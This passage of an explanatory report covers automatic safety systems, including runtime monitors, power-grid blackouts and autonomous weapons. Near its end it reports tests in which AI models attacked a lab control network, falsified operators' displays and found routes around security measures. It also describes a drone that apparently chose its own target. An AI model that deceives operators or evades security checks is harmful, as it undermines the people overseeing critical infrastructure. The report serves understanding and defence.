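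AECL then announced an independent turntable sensor and a hardware circuit that would stop the beam after a single excessive pulse. Leveson and Turner point out that the circuit protects against a wide range of hardware and software faults. Its designers only had to know how much radiation was too much, and didn't have to find the next bug. AECL also added a dead-man's switch, a pedal that the operator had to hold down while certain parts of the machine moved. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that companies still use.

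### Buncefield

Tank 912 at Buncefield had the extra safeguard that the water tank lacks. A gauge displayed the tank's gasoline level in the control room, and a separate switch, set higher, was supposed to sound an alarm and close the inlet valves if the level rose too far. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield* (2011), the British safety regulators' account of the accident's causes, describes how both the gauge and the switch failed.

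The gauge stuck at 3:05 a.m. on December 11, 2005, while the tank was filling. The tank's three high-level alarms all depended on the gauge's reading, so none sounded. The staff usually relied on the alarms and noticed nothing for two and a half hours, which would have been plenty of time to act. The separate switch also failed, and at 5:37 gasoline began to spill from the roof. More than 250,000 liters escaped before the vapor exploded shortly after 6:00. The fire lasted five days and over 40 people were injured, but nobody died, partly because it was early on a Sunday.

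The switch at Buncefield had a test lever, which a padlock was supposed to hold in its working position. The contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, and didn't fit it. Without it, the lever could drop after a test into a position that disabled the switch. The formula for a trip's reliability doesn't account for this, because it assumes that each test leaves the equipment working.

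The gauge and the switch were separate devices, but both depended on one contractor, Motherwell Control Systems, which had installed the switch and maintained the gauge. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, and nobody had found out why. Supervisors sometimes freed it themselves and didn't always log the fault. The COMAH Competent Authority observes that problems with the gauge made the site rely more on the switch, which was itself often inoperable, and that this in turn made the site rely more on the gauge. The managers never considered the two devices together. The emergency stop button on the control-room screen had also never been connected, and several supervisors didn't know this.

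Later versions of the gauge's software could sound an alarm if the level reading didn't match the filling data. The same check would catch the jammed gauge in the water tank.

The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* (2007) devotes nine recommendations to highly reliable systems for keeping fuel in its tanks. Two years later a fuel terminal in Puerto Rico exploded. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Caribbean Petroleum Tank Terminal Explosion and Multiple Tank Fires* (2015) lists the lack of redundant or independent safeguards against overfilling among the gaps in regulation.

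### The Simplex design

A trip waits until a measurement crosses a fixed limit and then stops the process. Runtime assurance checks a controller's commands during operation and replaces the unsafe ones, ideally without a shutdown. The best-known design is Simplex, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s. It pairs a complex controller, which performs well but is too complicated to verify, with a simple one that engineers have proved safe. Several times a second, or as often as the process requires, the system goes through these steps:

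1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. A monitor predicts the worst state the process could reach by the next check if it followed that command.
3. The monitor tests whether the simple controller could still keep the process within its limits from there.
4. If it could, the command goes through. If not, the simple controller takes over at once.

The takeover has to happen while recovery is still possible, which may be well before anything looks wrong. Suppose the tank's simple controller just closes the inlet valve, which takes 10 seconds, and the monitor checks the level once a second. If the valve can let in up to 0.2 m³/s more than flows out, the water can rise 20 mm a second. The designers cautiously assume that it keeps rising at that rate until the valve is shut. Waiting for the next check and then closing the valve can take 11 seconds, in which the water could rise 22 cm.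 If the rim is at 5 m, the simple controller must therefore take over by 4.78 m. At 4.9 m it would be too late, because the water could rise another 20 cm while the valve closed.

Simplex is attractive because engineers need to verify only the monitor, the simple controller and the switch between them, so the complex controller can contain bugs without endangering anyone. This is also why some engineers want to place learned controllers behind such monitors. But the proof of safety depends on a correct model of the process and accurate measurements. A suitable simple controller may also be hard to build. In an aircraft, the simple controller must be able to fly and land, and it is difficult to calculate every state from which it could recover. If the designers simplify this calculation by assuming the worst, the simple controller takes over more often than necessary and the machine loses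 much of the performance they wanted.

*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) lists runtime monitors and fallback policies as possible evidence that an AI agent is safe. The paper surveys four fields (power systems, vehicles and robots, high-performance computing, and communication networks) and finds too little runtime monitoring and formal verification in each.

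### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function makes smaller corrections. A filter limits each command so that the process slows down as it approaches a boundary, without handing over to another controller. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, cites these functions as a formal way to keep a system's actions within bounds.

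The first step is to choose a quantity that is positive when the process is safe and zero at the boundary. For the tank this is the remaining space, 5 − h, where h is the level in meters. The filter allows that space to shrink, but never faster than in proportion to what is left:

dh/dt ≤ α × (5 − h)

The constant α determines how abruptly the filter acts. A small α slows the water early, while a large one lets it rise quickly until it is near the rim. Since the level rises at a rate of (inflow − outflow) / area, the rule for the valve is

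(inflow − outflow) / area ≤ α × (5 − h)

With an area of 10 m² and α = 0.01 per second, the largest permitted net inflow is 0.1 × (5 − h) m³/s. This limit is 0.05 m³/s at 4.5 m, 0.01 m³/s at 4.9 m, and zero at the rim. The filter leaves commands within the limit unchanged and reduces larger ones to the limit.

The table compares this limit with the flow the tank's ordinary controller requests at the correct setpoint of 4 m and at the mistyped setpoint of 5.2 m. All flows are net inflows in m³/s, so a negative figure means the controller is lowering the level.

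| Level (m) | Permitted by filter | Requested, setpoint 4 m | Requested, setpoint 5.2 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| 4.0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 4.5 | 0.05 | −0.10 | 0.14 |
| 4.9 | 0.01 | −0.18 | 0.06 |
| 5.0 | 0 | −0.20 | 0.04 |

When the setpoint is correct, the filter never interferes while the level is above 3 m, but when it is mistyped, the filter overrides the controller the whole time. Without the filter, the tank would then overflow in about 90 seconds. With it, the space left below the rim shrinks to about 37% of its size every 100 seconds. Starting from 4 m, the level is 4.63 m after 100 seconds and 4.95 m after 300, and in theory it never reaches the rim.

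That guarantee assumes readings arrive immediately. If they arrive more than about 37 seconds late, the filter allows too much inflow for too long, and the level can rise above 5 m.

### When the reading is false

The filter can't measure the water any better than the controller can. Suppose both use the gauge that jammed at 3.9 m when the water was at 4 m. The filter calculates that 1.1 m of space remains and permits a net inflow of 0.11 m³/s. The controller requests only 0.02 m³/s, so the filter approves every command, and the water rises the remaining 1 m to the rim in 500 seconds, as it would without a filter.

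Small measurement errors matter too. Suppose the setpoint is mistyped and only the filter prevents an overflow. If the gauge reads 10 cm low, the filter steers the true level toward 5.1 m. If the gauge is accurate but the outflow meter reads 0.01 m³/s too high, the result is the same, because the filter lets in 0.01 m³/s too much even when the tank is full. Designers can allow for errors of this size by setting the limit at 4.8 m instead of 5 m. No fixed margin protects against a stuck gauge, because its error keeps growing.

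An attacker may also falsify sensor readings. Feng and colleagues describe attacks that deceive a vehicle's laser sensor, which can impair obstacle detection, or send the vehicle a false satellite position. They recommend hardware safeguards as well as runtime assurance. A filter with its own sensor is a real second layer of protection, but one that shares the controller's sensor protects only against bad commands, not bad measurements.

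### Known hazards with measurable limits

A machine can monitor a hazard that someone has identified in advance and that an instrument can measure, such as pressure, temperature, speed or radiation dose, and it does so far more consistently than a person. It can do this without identifying the cause of the trouble, as the Therac-25's single-pulse circuit shows. Its designers don't have to foresee all the consequences either. Before Buncefield, according to *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, experts would have expected an overflowing gasoline tank to cause a flash fire or a pool fire, with perhaps one death. The explosion was much more violent, but a working switch would still have prevented it by stopping the overflow.

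Machines can't prevent other hazards by enforcing a limit. An insulin pump that enforces a maximum dose can't detect whether the wearer is about to skip lunch. A radiation machine that stops excessive pulses can still give a correct dose to the wrong patient. Designers also overlook hazards that they could have measured. The British guide notes that the fuel-tank calculations Chambers and colleagues reviewed did not identify every event that could start an overflow.

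Those gaps limit what better equipment can achieve. If the designers have provided for 90% of the dangerous faults that will occur, and the trip stops 99% of those, it stops about 89% of all dangerous faults. Making the trip ten times as reliable would raise this only to about 90%, while providing for half the faults they missed would raise it to about 94%.

People sometimes notice what the designers left out. At Buncefield, tanker drivers and passers-by saw the vapor cloud and warned the staff. Someone pressed the fire alarm, which automatically started the firefighting water pump, as designed. A spark from the pump probably set off the explosion.

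## What happens when energy systems run automatically?

A power grid can't run without unattended automation. Generators have to supply almost exactly as much electricity as customers use from one second to the next, and after a large failure the grid may need a response before anyone in a control room has read the first alarm. Engineers can still choose how much operators can observe and at what point protective devices act. Those choices explain much of what went wrong in the major blackouts in North America in 2003 and in Spain and Portugal in 2025.

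### Frequency and inertia

Most large power plants contain spinning generators that turn in step with one another. Their alternating current completes 50 cycles a second, or 50 hertz (Hz), in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. When customers draw more power than the plants supply, the difference comes from the energy of the spinning generators, so they slow down and the frequency falls across the grid. Too much supply speeds them up and raises the frequency. A grid's controllers can therefore use frequency to check whether supply matches demand, much as the tank's controllers use the water level to check whether inflow matches outflow. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the official report on the 2003 failure, notes that large frequency deviations cause vibrations that can damage turbine blades and other equipment.

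Inertia is the tendency of the grid's spinning machines to keep turning. In *Inertia and the Power Grid*, Denholm, Mai and colleagues (2020) compare it to a bicycle that coasts when the rider stops pedaling. Inertia can make up for a failed power plant for only a few seconds, but that gives slower equipment time to respond.

The speed of the fall follows from the conservation of energy. Let S be the combined rating of the generators in gigavolt-amperes (GVA), which for this purpose are the same as gigawatts. The inertia constant, H, is the number of seconds for which the spinning machines could supply that full rating from their stored energy alone, so the stored energy is H × S. The energy of a spinning object depends on the square of its speed, and a 1% drop in speed therefore releases about 2% of it. If the grid suddenly loses an amount of supply ΔP, and its normal frequency is f₀, then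 at first

rate of fall = f₀ × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

If a 50 Hz grid with 30 GVA of generators and an inertia constant of 5 seconds loses a plant supplying 1.5 GW, the frequency falls by 50 × 1.5 / (2 × 5 × 30) = 0.25 Hz each second. If nothing responds, the frequency reaches 49 Hz in four seconds, the level at which grids in continental Europe start disconnecting customers.

No person could act in time. North American control centers exchange live measurements every two to four seconds, so the frequency might already be close to 49 Hz when an operator gets the first reading that shows any drop. On a grid ten times as large, though, the same loss would take 40 seconds to have the same effect.

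### Automatic responses

Several automatic systems respond to a failure before people do. The speeds below are approximate.

| Response | What it does | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Inertia | Spinning machines give up stored energy | Immediate, for a few seconds |
| Protective relays | Disconnect a faulty line or machine | From a fraction of a second to a few seconds |
| Batteries and other electronic sources | Change their output | A fraction of a second |
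| Load shedding | Disconnects blocks of customers | A fraction of a second after frequency crosses a limit |
| Governors | Open or close valves at power plants | Seconds |
| Automatic generation control | Sends plants new output targets | From several seconds to minutes |
| Operators | Reschedule power flows or disconnect customers | From minutes to an hour |

A governor lets more steam or water into a turbine when its generator slows down. Denholm and colleagues illustrate it with a pair of spinning balls much like James Watt's. Because a governor responds in proportion to the frequency error, it stops the frequency from falling further but leaves it slightly low, just as the tank with a faulty outflow meter settled a little above its setpoint. Automatic generation control, software in a control center, then removes the remaining error. It also keeps power exchanges with neighboring grids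 on schedule.

If the frequency falls too far, load shedding cuts off some customers to keep the power on for the rest. In most of the United States, this starts at 59.5 Hz, less than 1% below normal.

Protective relays have the narrower job of saving individual pieces of equipment. The most common kind on transmission lines divides the voltage by the current. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so the relay treats a low result as a sign of a fault and opens the line's circuit breakers. It does so immediately for faults on the nearest 80% of the line and after a slight delay for faults near the far end. After a longer delay, it also responds to faults well beyond the line, in case another relay has failed.

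Wind turbines, solar panels and batteries connect to the grid through power electronics and don't automatically add inertia. As they replace conventional plants, the frequency falls faster after a failure, but they can also respond faster than those plants. Suppose the governors in the earlier example start acting after half a second and increase output steadily until they replace the missing 1.5 GW at 3.5 seconds. The table compares this case with a grid that has half the inertia, ignoring the slight drop in demand as frequency falls.

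| Inertia constant | Response | Initial fall (Hz per second) | Lowest frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | None | 0.25 | Below 49 Hz after 4 seconds |
| 5 s | Governors, complete at 3.5 s | 0.25 | 49.5 Hz |
| 2.5 s | The same governors | 0.5 | 49.0 Hz |
| 2.5 s | Batteries, from 0.2 s, complete at 1 s | 0.5 | 49.7 Hz |

With fast enough equipment, a grid with less inertia does better than one with more. Texas, whose grid is much smaller than the other two main US grids, got 58% of its power from wind at one point in 2019, partly by letting noncritical customers' equipment respond to changes in frequency. *Fast Frequency Response Concepts and BPS Reliability Needs* (2020), from NERC, the organization that sets North American reliability standards, names Texas and Quebec as the places where declining inertia matters first. The faster frequency can fall, the more such a grid depends on automation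 that acts too quickly for anyone to supervise.

### Ohio, August 2003

On August 14, 2003, two organizations were supposed to monitor the transmission lines of northern Ohio. FirstEnergy, a utility, operated the lines from its control room, and MISO, a regional coordinator, was meant to spot dangers and warn the utilities. By 2:15 p.m., both had lost an essential tool without knowing it.

MISO had lost its state estimator, the software that combines measurements into a consistent picture of the grid. A second program uses this picture to test what would happen if another line failed. The estimator had given a bad result at 12:15 because its data didn't show that one line was out of service. An analyst corrected the problem but forgot to set the estimator to run automatically every five minutes again, and went to lunch. Colleagues noticed the mistake at about 2:40, but by then another line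 had failed and the estimator's data were wrong again. The estimator was not back in full automatic operation until 4:04, two minutes before the blackout began to spread out of control.

Shortly after 2:14, FirstEnergy lost its alarms when the alarm program stalled while processing one event and new data piled up behind it. The rest of the control system kept collecting accurate measurements and sending them to MISO and a neighboring utility. But the operators relied on alarms to identify which of a vast number of readings needed attention, and they took the absence of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. FirstEnergy had no alarm for a failure of the alarm system. A watchdog timer on the alarm program would probably have caught the fault.

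When the main computer running the alarms failed at 2:41, its software, still stalled, moved automatically to a backup computer, which failed 13 minutes later. Both failures triggered automatic pages to the company's IT staff, who restarted the main computer by 3:08 and saw its programs running. The alarms were still frozen, but the staff didn't ask the control room whether they worked.

Then FirstEnergy's largest lines began to fail.

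| Time (p.m.) | Line | Load when it failed, as a share of its emergency rating |
|---|---|---|
| 3:05:41 | Harding–Chamberlin | 44% |
| 3:32:03 | Hanna–Juniper | 88% |
| 3:41:35 | Star–South Canton | 93% |
| 4:05:57 | Sammis–Star | Over 120% |

The first three lines to fail were carrying less than their limit, but they touched trees that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall. Each time a line disconnected, its power moved to the others, and from 3:39 smaller lines began to overheat, sag and fail as well.

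People outside FirstEnergy noticed signs of trouble before its operators did. AEP, the utility at the other end of the Star–South Canton line, phoned at 2:32 to say that the line had briefly disconnected, and phoned again at 3:19. FirstEnergy's operators replied that they had no alarms and saw no problem. AEP's staff then decided to treat their instruments' record of the event as a "fluke." Staff at the Perry nuclear plant called three times about voltage swings and warned that the plant might not stay running. At 3:42 a FirstEnergy operator told the IT staff, "Nothing seems to be updating on the computers." The operators had rarely shared such clues with one another, and the one responsible for voltage worked across the hall from the others.

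FirstEnergy had time to act for most of this period. After the first line failed, industry rules gave it 30 minutes to rearrange its power flows so that the grid could survive another failure. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force calculated that disconnecting 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis–Star line failed could have prevented the wider blackout, although it thought 3:46 might already have been too late. FirstEnergy had no equipment to disconnect demand automatically, and its operators didn't try to do it by hand.

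The relay on the Sammis–Star line measured a heavy current and a low voltage and disconnected the line as if there were a short circuit, although the line had not touched a tree. Over the next few minutes, relays on many other lines did the same, because their backup function couldn't distinguish a distant fault from an overloaded grid. Power surged around Lake Erie to the customers who were still connected, which overloaded more lines. By 4:13, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down.

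The blackout affected an area with about 50 million people and 61,800 MW of demand. Some places had no power for four days, and estimates of the cost in the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion. Most of New England and the Canadian Maritime Provinces kept power because they separated from the failing grid and balanced their own supply and demand.

The local problem went uncorrected mainly because FirstEnergy didn't know which of its lines were in service. The company's automatic generation control also stopped working that afternoon, for two periods of about 13 minutes, but this had no apparent effect on the blackout. The failure spread as far as it did because of the settings on protective relays. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that utilities hadn't coordinated these settings to limit a cascade and had never intended them for that purpose.

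NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) traces these causes to the decisions and omissions of people and organizations, and says that blaming a tree "serves no useful purpose." FirstEnergy's staff knew that the alarms had failed before. The company had already decided to replace the control system, which had not had a major update since 1998.

### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

The Iberian blackout began with a voltage problem, not a frequency problem. Unlike frequency, voltage varies from place to place and depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid in every cycle without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, while lightly loaded transmission lines produce reactive power and raise the voltage.

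A panel of 49 experts from European grid operators and regulators published its final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a presentation of the findings by the association of European transmission operators, calls the event the first overvoltage blackout of its kind in Europe. Together with Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a detailed account of the report, it gives this sequence:

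| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:22 | Power flows oscillate twice. Operators calm them by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, which also raises the voltage |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to climb as large renewable plants begin reducing output, by about 500 MW in all |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with the loss of 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect (727 MW) |
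| 12:33:17–18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect (928 MW) |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France stops |

Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand and Portugal 5,900 MW, according to Digital Substation, a trade publication. That was all the demand on both mainland grids. Restoring power took up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

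Most of Spain's renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, so the reactive power they absorbed was always proportional to the power they produced. For example, if a solar plant that produces 100 MW and absorbs 20 units of reactive power cuts production to 50 MW, it absorbs only 10 units, and the voltage rises. A plant that controlled voltage would respond by absorbing more. EPRI (2025), an electricity research institute, found that Spain had for many years required plants to be capable of voltage control but had not used that capability. Some conventional power plants also absorbed less reactive power than the rules required and faced no financial penalty.

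When the voltage got too high, automatic protection disconnected plants to save their equipment. This removed the reactive power they had been absorbing, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. A simple calculation shows how such a cascade can either stop or run away. Suppose a first loss of L megawatts raises the voltage enough to disconnect another k × L, which in turn disconnects k² × L, and so on. If k is less than 1, the total loss is

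L / (1 − k)

With a first loss of 355 MW, the total is 710 MW if k is 0.5 and 3,550 MW if k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the losses continue until something else stops them or nothing is left. The second and third losses in Spain were each larger than the one before.

The value of k depends on how many plants will disconnect if the voltage rises slightly. Spain let the voltage of its main 400 kV grid reach 435 kV at times, but plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, so the margin was at most 5 kV. Under the 420 kV limit used elsewhere in Europe, it would have been 15 or 20 kV. Some plants had protection set to act below the required level, and some disconnected instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass.

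Spanish operators could have lowered the voltage with shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but they had no time to do so. Staff switched the reactors by hand and had disconnected some of them minutes earlier, when the oscillations made the voltage too low. At 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use. Someone had to decide to connect more and then do the switching, but the voltage began its final climb only 79 seconds before Spain and Portugal started to lose synchrony with the rest of the European grid.

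Automatic load shedding worked as designed, but it was designed for a shortage of generation and a falling frequency. Disconnecting customers doesn't fix an overvoltage, and can make it worse by reducing the load on the lines. According to the panel's simulations, more inertia wouldn't have prevented the separation from the European grid either, because the plants disconnected too quickly.

Automation contributed more directly here than it had in Ohio, because the plants' own protective devices spread the failure. Most of these devices worked as their owners had set them. Disconnecting kept each plant safe but harmed the grid. The main problem was the settings and the rules for controlling voltage. A smaller problem was that grid operators could neither monitor nor control most small rooftop solar systems, some of which also disconnected as the voltage rose.

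The organizations involved differed in emphasis. In a June 2025 report, the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica (2025) called for a review of overvoltage settings to prevent plants from disconnecting incorrectly. The Spanish government's report that month ruled out a cyberattack and, according to Enlit World, also faulted miscalculations by the grid operator. The European panel deliberately assigned no liability.

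The panel recommended more automation, in the form of shunt reactors that switch themselves. It also wanted grid operators to check plants' protection settings and investigate every unexpected disconnection, even on ordinary days. A relay acts too quickly for anyone to supervise, but people can inspect its settings months beforehand.

### AI in grids and power plants

None of the causes that investigators found for either blackout involved AI, but companies are now adding it to the same control rooms. According to the research organization RAND, grid operators already use AI to monitor transmission lines, isolate faults and predict changes in supply and demand. More ambitious uses are mostly still at the planning stage. Al-Refai and colleagues write that AI agents are increasingly proposed for power systems and other critical fields. Inadequate human oversight was among the gaps they found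 in all four fields they surveyed.

Yggdrasil, an oil and gas development in the North Sea, shows how companies intend to divide work between operators and software. Its owner, Aker BP, plans to start production in 2027 and run the three platforms from a control room on shore. Two of them will normally have nobody aboard. Siemens Energy supplies the control systems, and in Power Magazine the company's Gerhard Koch describes AI that will flag unusual readings, rank tasks by urgency and draft shift plans. Operators will keep the final authority, and conventional control software that behaves predictably will remain in place. A long-term aim is to start the plant at the press of one button. Starting such a plant requires bringing pumps and compressors back in an exact order, and one mistake can lose a week's production.

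Siemens Energy has a commercial interest in promoting these systems, but Koch acknowledges that an AI program that gives a slightly different answer each time is unsuitable for running a process plant, even if it may be fine for drafting a report. Koch also wants operators to be able to trace and verify every decision.

In a RAND study, economist Ismael Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues modeled the use of AI in Europe's grid during a bitterly cold week. AI that adjusted heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings more than doubled the grid's energy reserves and cut average costs by about 10%. AI that moved demand to cheaper hours improved reserves but had little effect on prices, and automatic control of wind turbines saved almost nothing. The first two applications control demand, where a mistake would usually do less harm than opening the wrong circuit breaker. Even so, the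 researchers warned that an AI could make erratic decisions in emergencies that its training data hardly covered, or divert energy from older, less efficient homes because that improved the grid's overall performance.

In a separate working paper, RAND researchers simulated a grid with several operators thousands of times, gradually increasing how many operators used AI. The grid performed well at first, but its performance began to decline once enough operators had AI. Operators with AI chose from a much wider range of actions, which those without it struggled to understand and respond to.

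The result comes from a simulation, and the explanation depends on some operators using AI while others don't, so it doesn't show that a grid run entirely by AI would perform badly. But any real grid would probably go through such a mixture before AI ran all of it, because utilities adopt equipment at different times. The result also suggests that testing one company's AI by itself isn't enough. Similarly, checking that each Spanish plant could protect its own equipment did not show what would happen when many disconnected together. RAND recommends that regulators set up test environments for AI and require power companies to report where they use it.

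Gartner, a technology research company, predicted in 2026 that misconfigured AI would shut down critical national infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028.

### False readings on operators' screens

Giving a person final authority over an AI system does little good if the readings on the screen are false. FirstEnergy's frozen alarms and the stuck gauge at Buncefield misled operators by accident, but an intruder can mislead them on purpose. The best-known example is Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010. It damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant while the operators' screens showed normal readings.

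*Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos, Largman et al., 2026) treats falsified measurements as a distinct class of attack on power systems. It also cites the 2015 and 2016 attacks on Ukraine's grid as proof that intruders can cause large-scale physical effects through computers.

AI may make such attacks faster. In October 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen reported on tests of advanced AI models against an isolated laboratory copy of a factory's control network. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*, the models achieved all eight of the firm's objectives. One model found that it could send commands to the equipment and falsify the operators' displays at the same time. In another run, a model took just over 16 minutes to get from the edge of the network to the part that controls machinery.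 Security measures slowed the models or flagged unusual activity, but the models often found another way. The test rules required the models to wait for a person's approval before any physical action, a restriction a real attacker would have no reason to impose.

Operators can expose a false display by checking it against a separately wired gauge or by phoning someone who can see the equipment. In 2003, AEP and the Perry plant phoned FirstEnergy's operators with accurate reports, but the operators trusted their own screens instead. Training for attacks that falsify displays therefore has to cover when operators should stop trusting their screens.

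An automatic trip with its own sensor would still work if both the controller and the display were compromised, provided an intruder couldn't reach it through the network or change its settings.

Intruders have already caused physical damage without such elaborate deception. Help Net Security reports that within six months, attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and forced a British gas-fired power plant offline for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed any of these incidents to AI.

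## What happens when weapons select and attack targets automatically?

Weapons that fire without waiting for a person's approval have defended ships and military bases for decades. In Ukraine, drones now routinely finish an attack after their pilots have lost contact. Unlike a power plant, a weapon causes grave harm when it works as designed, so the main danger is an attack on the wrong target. Few such errors are publicly known, so much of the debate is about how much damage an error could do before someone stopped the weapon.

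### An attack as a feedback loop

In any attack, people or machines search for targets, identify what they find, decide whether to attack, fire, and assess the result before starting again. Different weapons automate different steps.

| Weapon | Search | Identify | Decide | Fire | Assess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close-in ship gun, automatic mode | Machine | Machine | Machine, unless the crew stops it | Machine | Machine |
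| Patriot, semi-automatic mode | Machine | Machine and crew | Crew | Machine | Machine and crew |
| Patriot, automatic mode | Machine | Machine and crew | Machine, unless the crew stops it | Machine | Machine and crew |
| Loitering munition such as Harpy | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine | Nobody, unless someone is watching the area |
| Drone that loses its link after an operator marks a target | Operator | Operator | Operator | Machine | Sometimes a second drone with a camera |

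A close-in gun, such as the US Navy's Phalanx, is a ship's last defense against missiles. It is effective to roughly 1,500 meters, a distance that a missile flying at 300 meters a second covers in five seconds. A crew can't approve each burst in that time, so it switches on the automatic mode beforehand and intervenes only to stop the gun. The gun tracks both the missile and its own shells by radar and corrects its aim, much as a water tank's controller corrects the water level.

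This feedback improves the gun's accuracy but can't correct a mistaken identification. During the Gulf War in 1991, a Phalanx on the US frigate *Jarrett* fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship *Missouri* had released to confuse enemy missiles, and a few rounds hit the *Missouri*. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, points out that a Patriot air-defense battery likewise has no sensor that could detect that it has shot down a friendly aircraft.

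Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also compares two weapons that guide themselves to enemy radars after launch. An aircraft crew chooses a known or likely radar as the HARM missile's target, and the missile flies for about four and a half minutes. The Harpy, a loitering munition, chooses its own target. It circles for more than two and a half hours and dives into any suitable radar it finds, so its operators need to know only roughly where the radars might be.

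### Drones in Ukraine

Both sides in Ukraine jam radio signals so heavily that drones often lose contact with their pilots just before impact. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* describes a function called target lock, which many Ukrainian drones have for this reason. The pilot finds and marks a target on the video feed, and software keeps the drone pointed at it even if the link fails. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone pilot who now analyzes operations for a Ukrainian regiment, says people are still substantially involved in all the systems now in the field, especially in choosing the target.

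VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes one such attack, on a warehouse that a Russian drone team was using near the border village of Borysivka. Jamming had brought down two ordinary drones. The crew of a third drone, a Bumblebee, checked the building against a digital map, locked onto it and handed control to the software. The Bumblebee lost contact with the crew on its way down and hit the outer wall. Another drone filmed the explosion.

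Both sides are known to use target lock, but the scale of its use is unclear. Ukraine's defense ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. Outsiders can't easily check that figure. Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026), by a weapons specialist, finds no reliable count of drones with autonomous functions, but reports suggest they are a small share of the millions both sides have used.

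The best-documented case of a drone choosing its own target happened on July 6, 2026. Russian operators launched about six small drones toward a gas station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, 14 km from the front. One missed and exploded against the wall of an apartment building, killing three of the people sheltering there: Oleksiy Svirin, Roman Karpiy and Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student.

Ukrainian investigators found that the drones had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. Two contained an inexpensive Nvidia minicomputer, and its unencrypted memory held terrain images for navigation and code specifying what to attack. The investigators concluded that the software had probably chosen the station's propane tanks as a target. The New York Times first reported this evidence, which is physical and detailed but comes from one side in the war.

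Commentators also disagree about how autonomous the attack was. The strongest label is in the title of Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026). Hindustan Times says that operators sent the drone to an area without designating a target, while Salon says that people chose the gas station and software chose only the aim point. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) says more cautiously that the software "appeared" to select the target by visual recognition.

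The drone missed what it was apparently aiming at, so the deaths do not show that the software mistook civilians for a military target. A drone with a pilot can miss too, but nobody could steer this one away at the last moment. Scharre describes a 1999 attack in which a US airman was guiding a weapon by video toward a suspected Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clear enough to show what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the airman steered the weapon into an empty field.

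Other claims of autonomous attacks rest on less evidence. According to Salon, Ukrainian analysts found that V2U drones recovered in late 2025 no longer had the equipment an operator would need to control them. That suggests Russia built the V2U to find targets by itself, but it doesn't show how often the drone has done so. In 2021, a United Nations panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya had been able to attack without a data link. The panel didn't establish that one had chosen a target and killed someone.

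Ship guns and other automatic defenses are much more common. At least 30 countries had them by 2016, according to Scharre. They protect ships, bases and vehicles with people aboard or nearby, who can watch the weapon and physically disable it.

### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

During the US-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Patriot uses radar and missiles against both aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it (Hawley, *Patriot Wars*, 2017). Hawley, a US Army psychologist, had worked on the system since the late 1970s.

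On the night of March 22, a British Tornado was descending through about 18,000 feet toward its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, the kind that attacks radars, apparently heading straight for the battery. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists the computer's classification criteria among the contributing factors. The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of just those Iraq was known to have, and were so broad that a descending aircraft could meet them.

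Aircraft normally identify themselves as friendly by answering a coded radio signal, a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). The Tornado's IFF didn't respond, probably because its power supply had failed without triggering a cockpit warning. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler IFF signal that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a neighboring battery and had limited information about the surrounding airspace.

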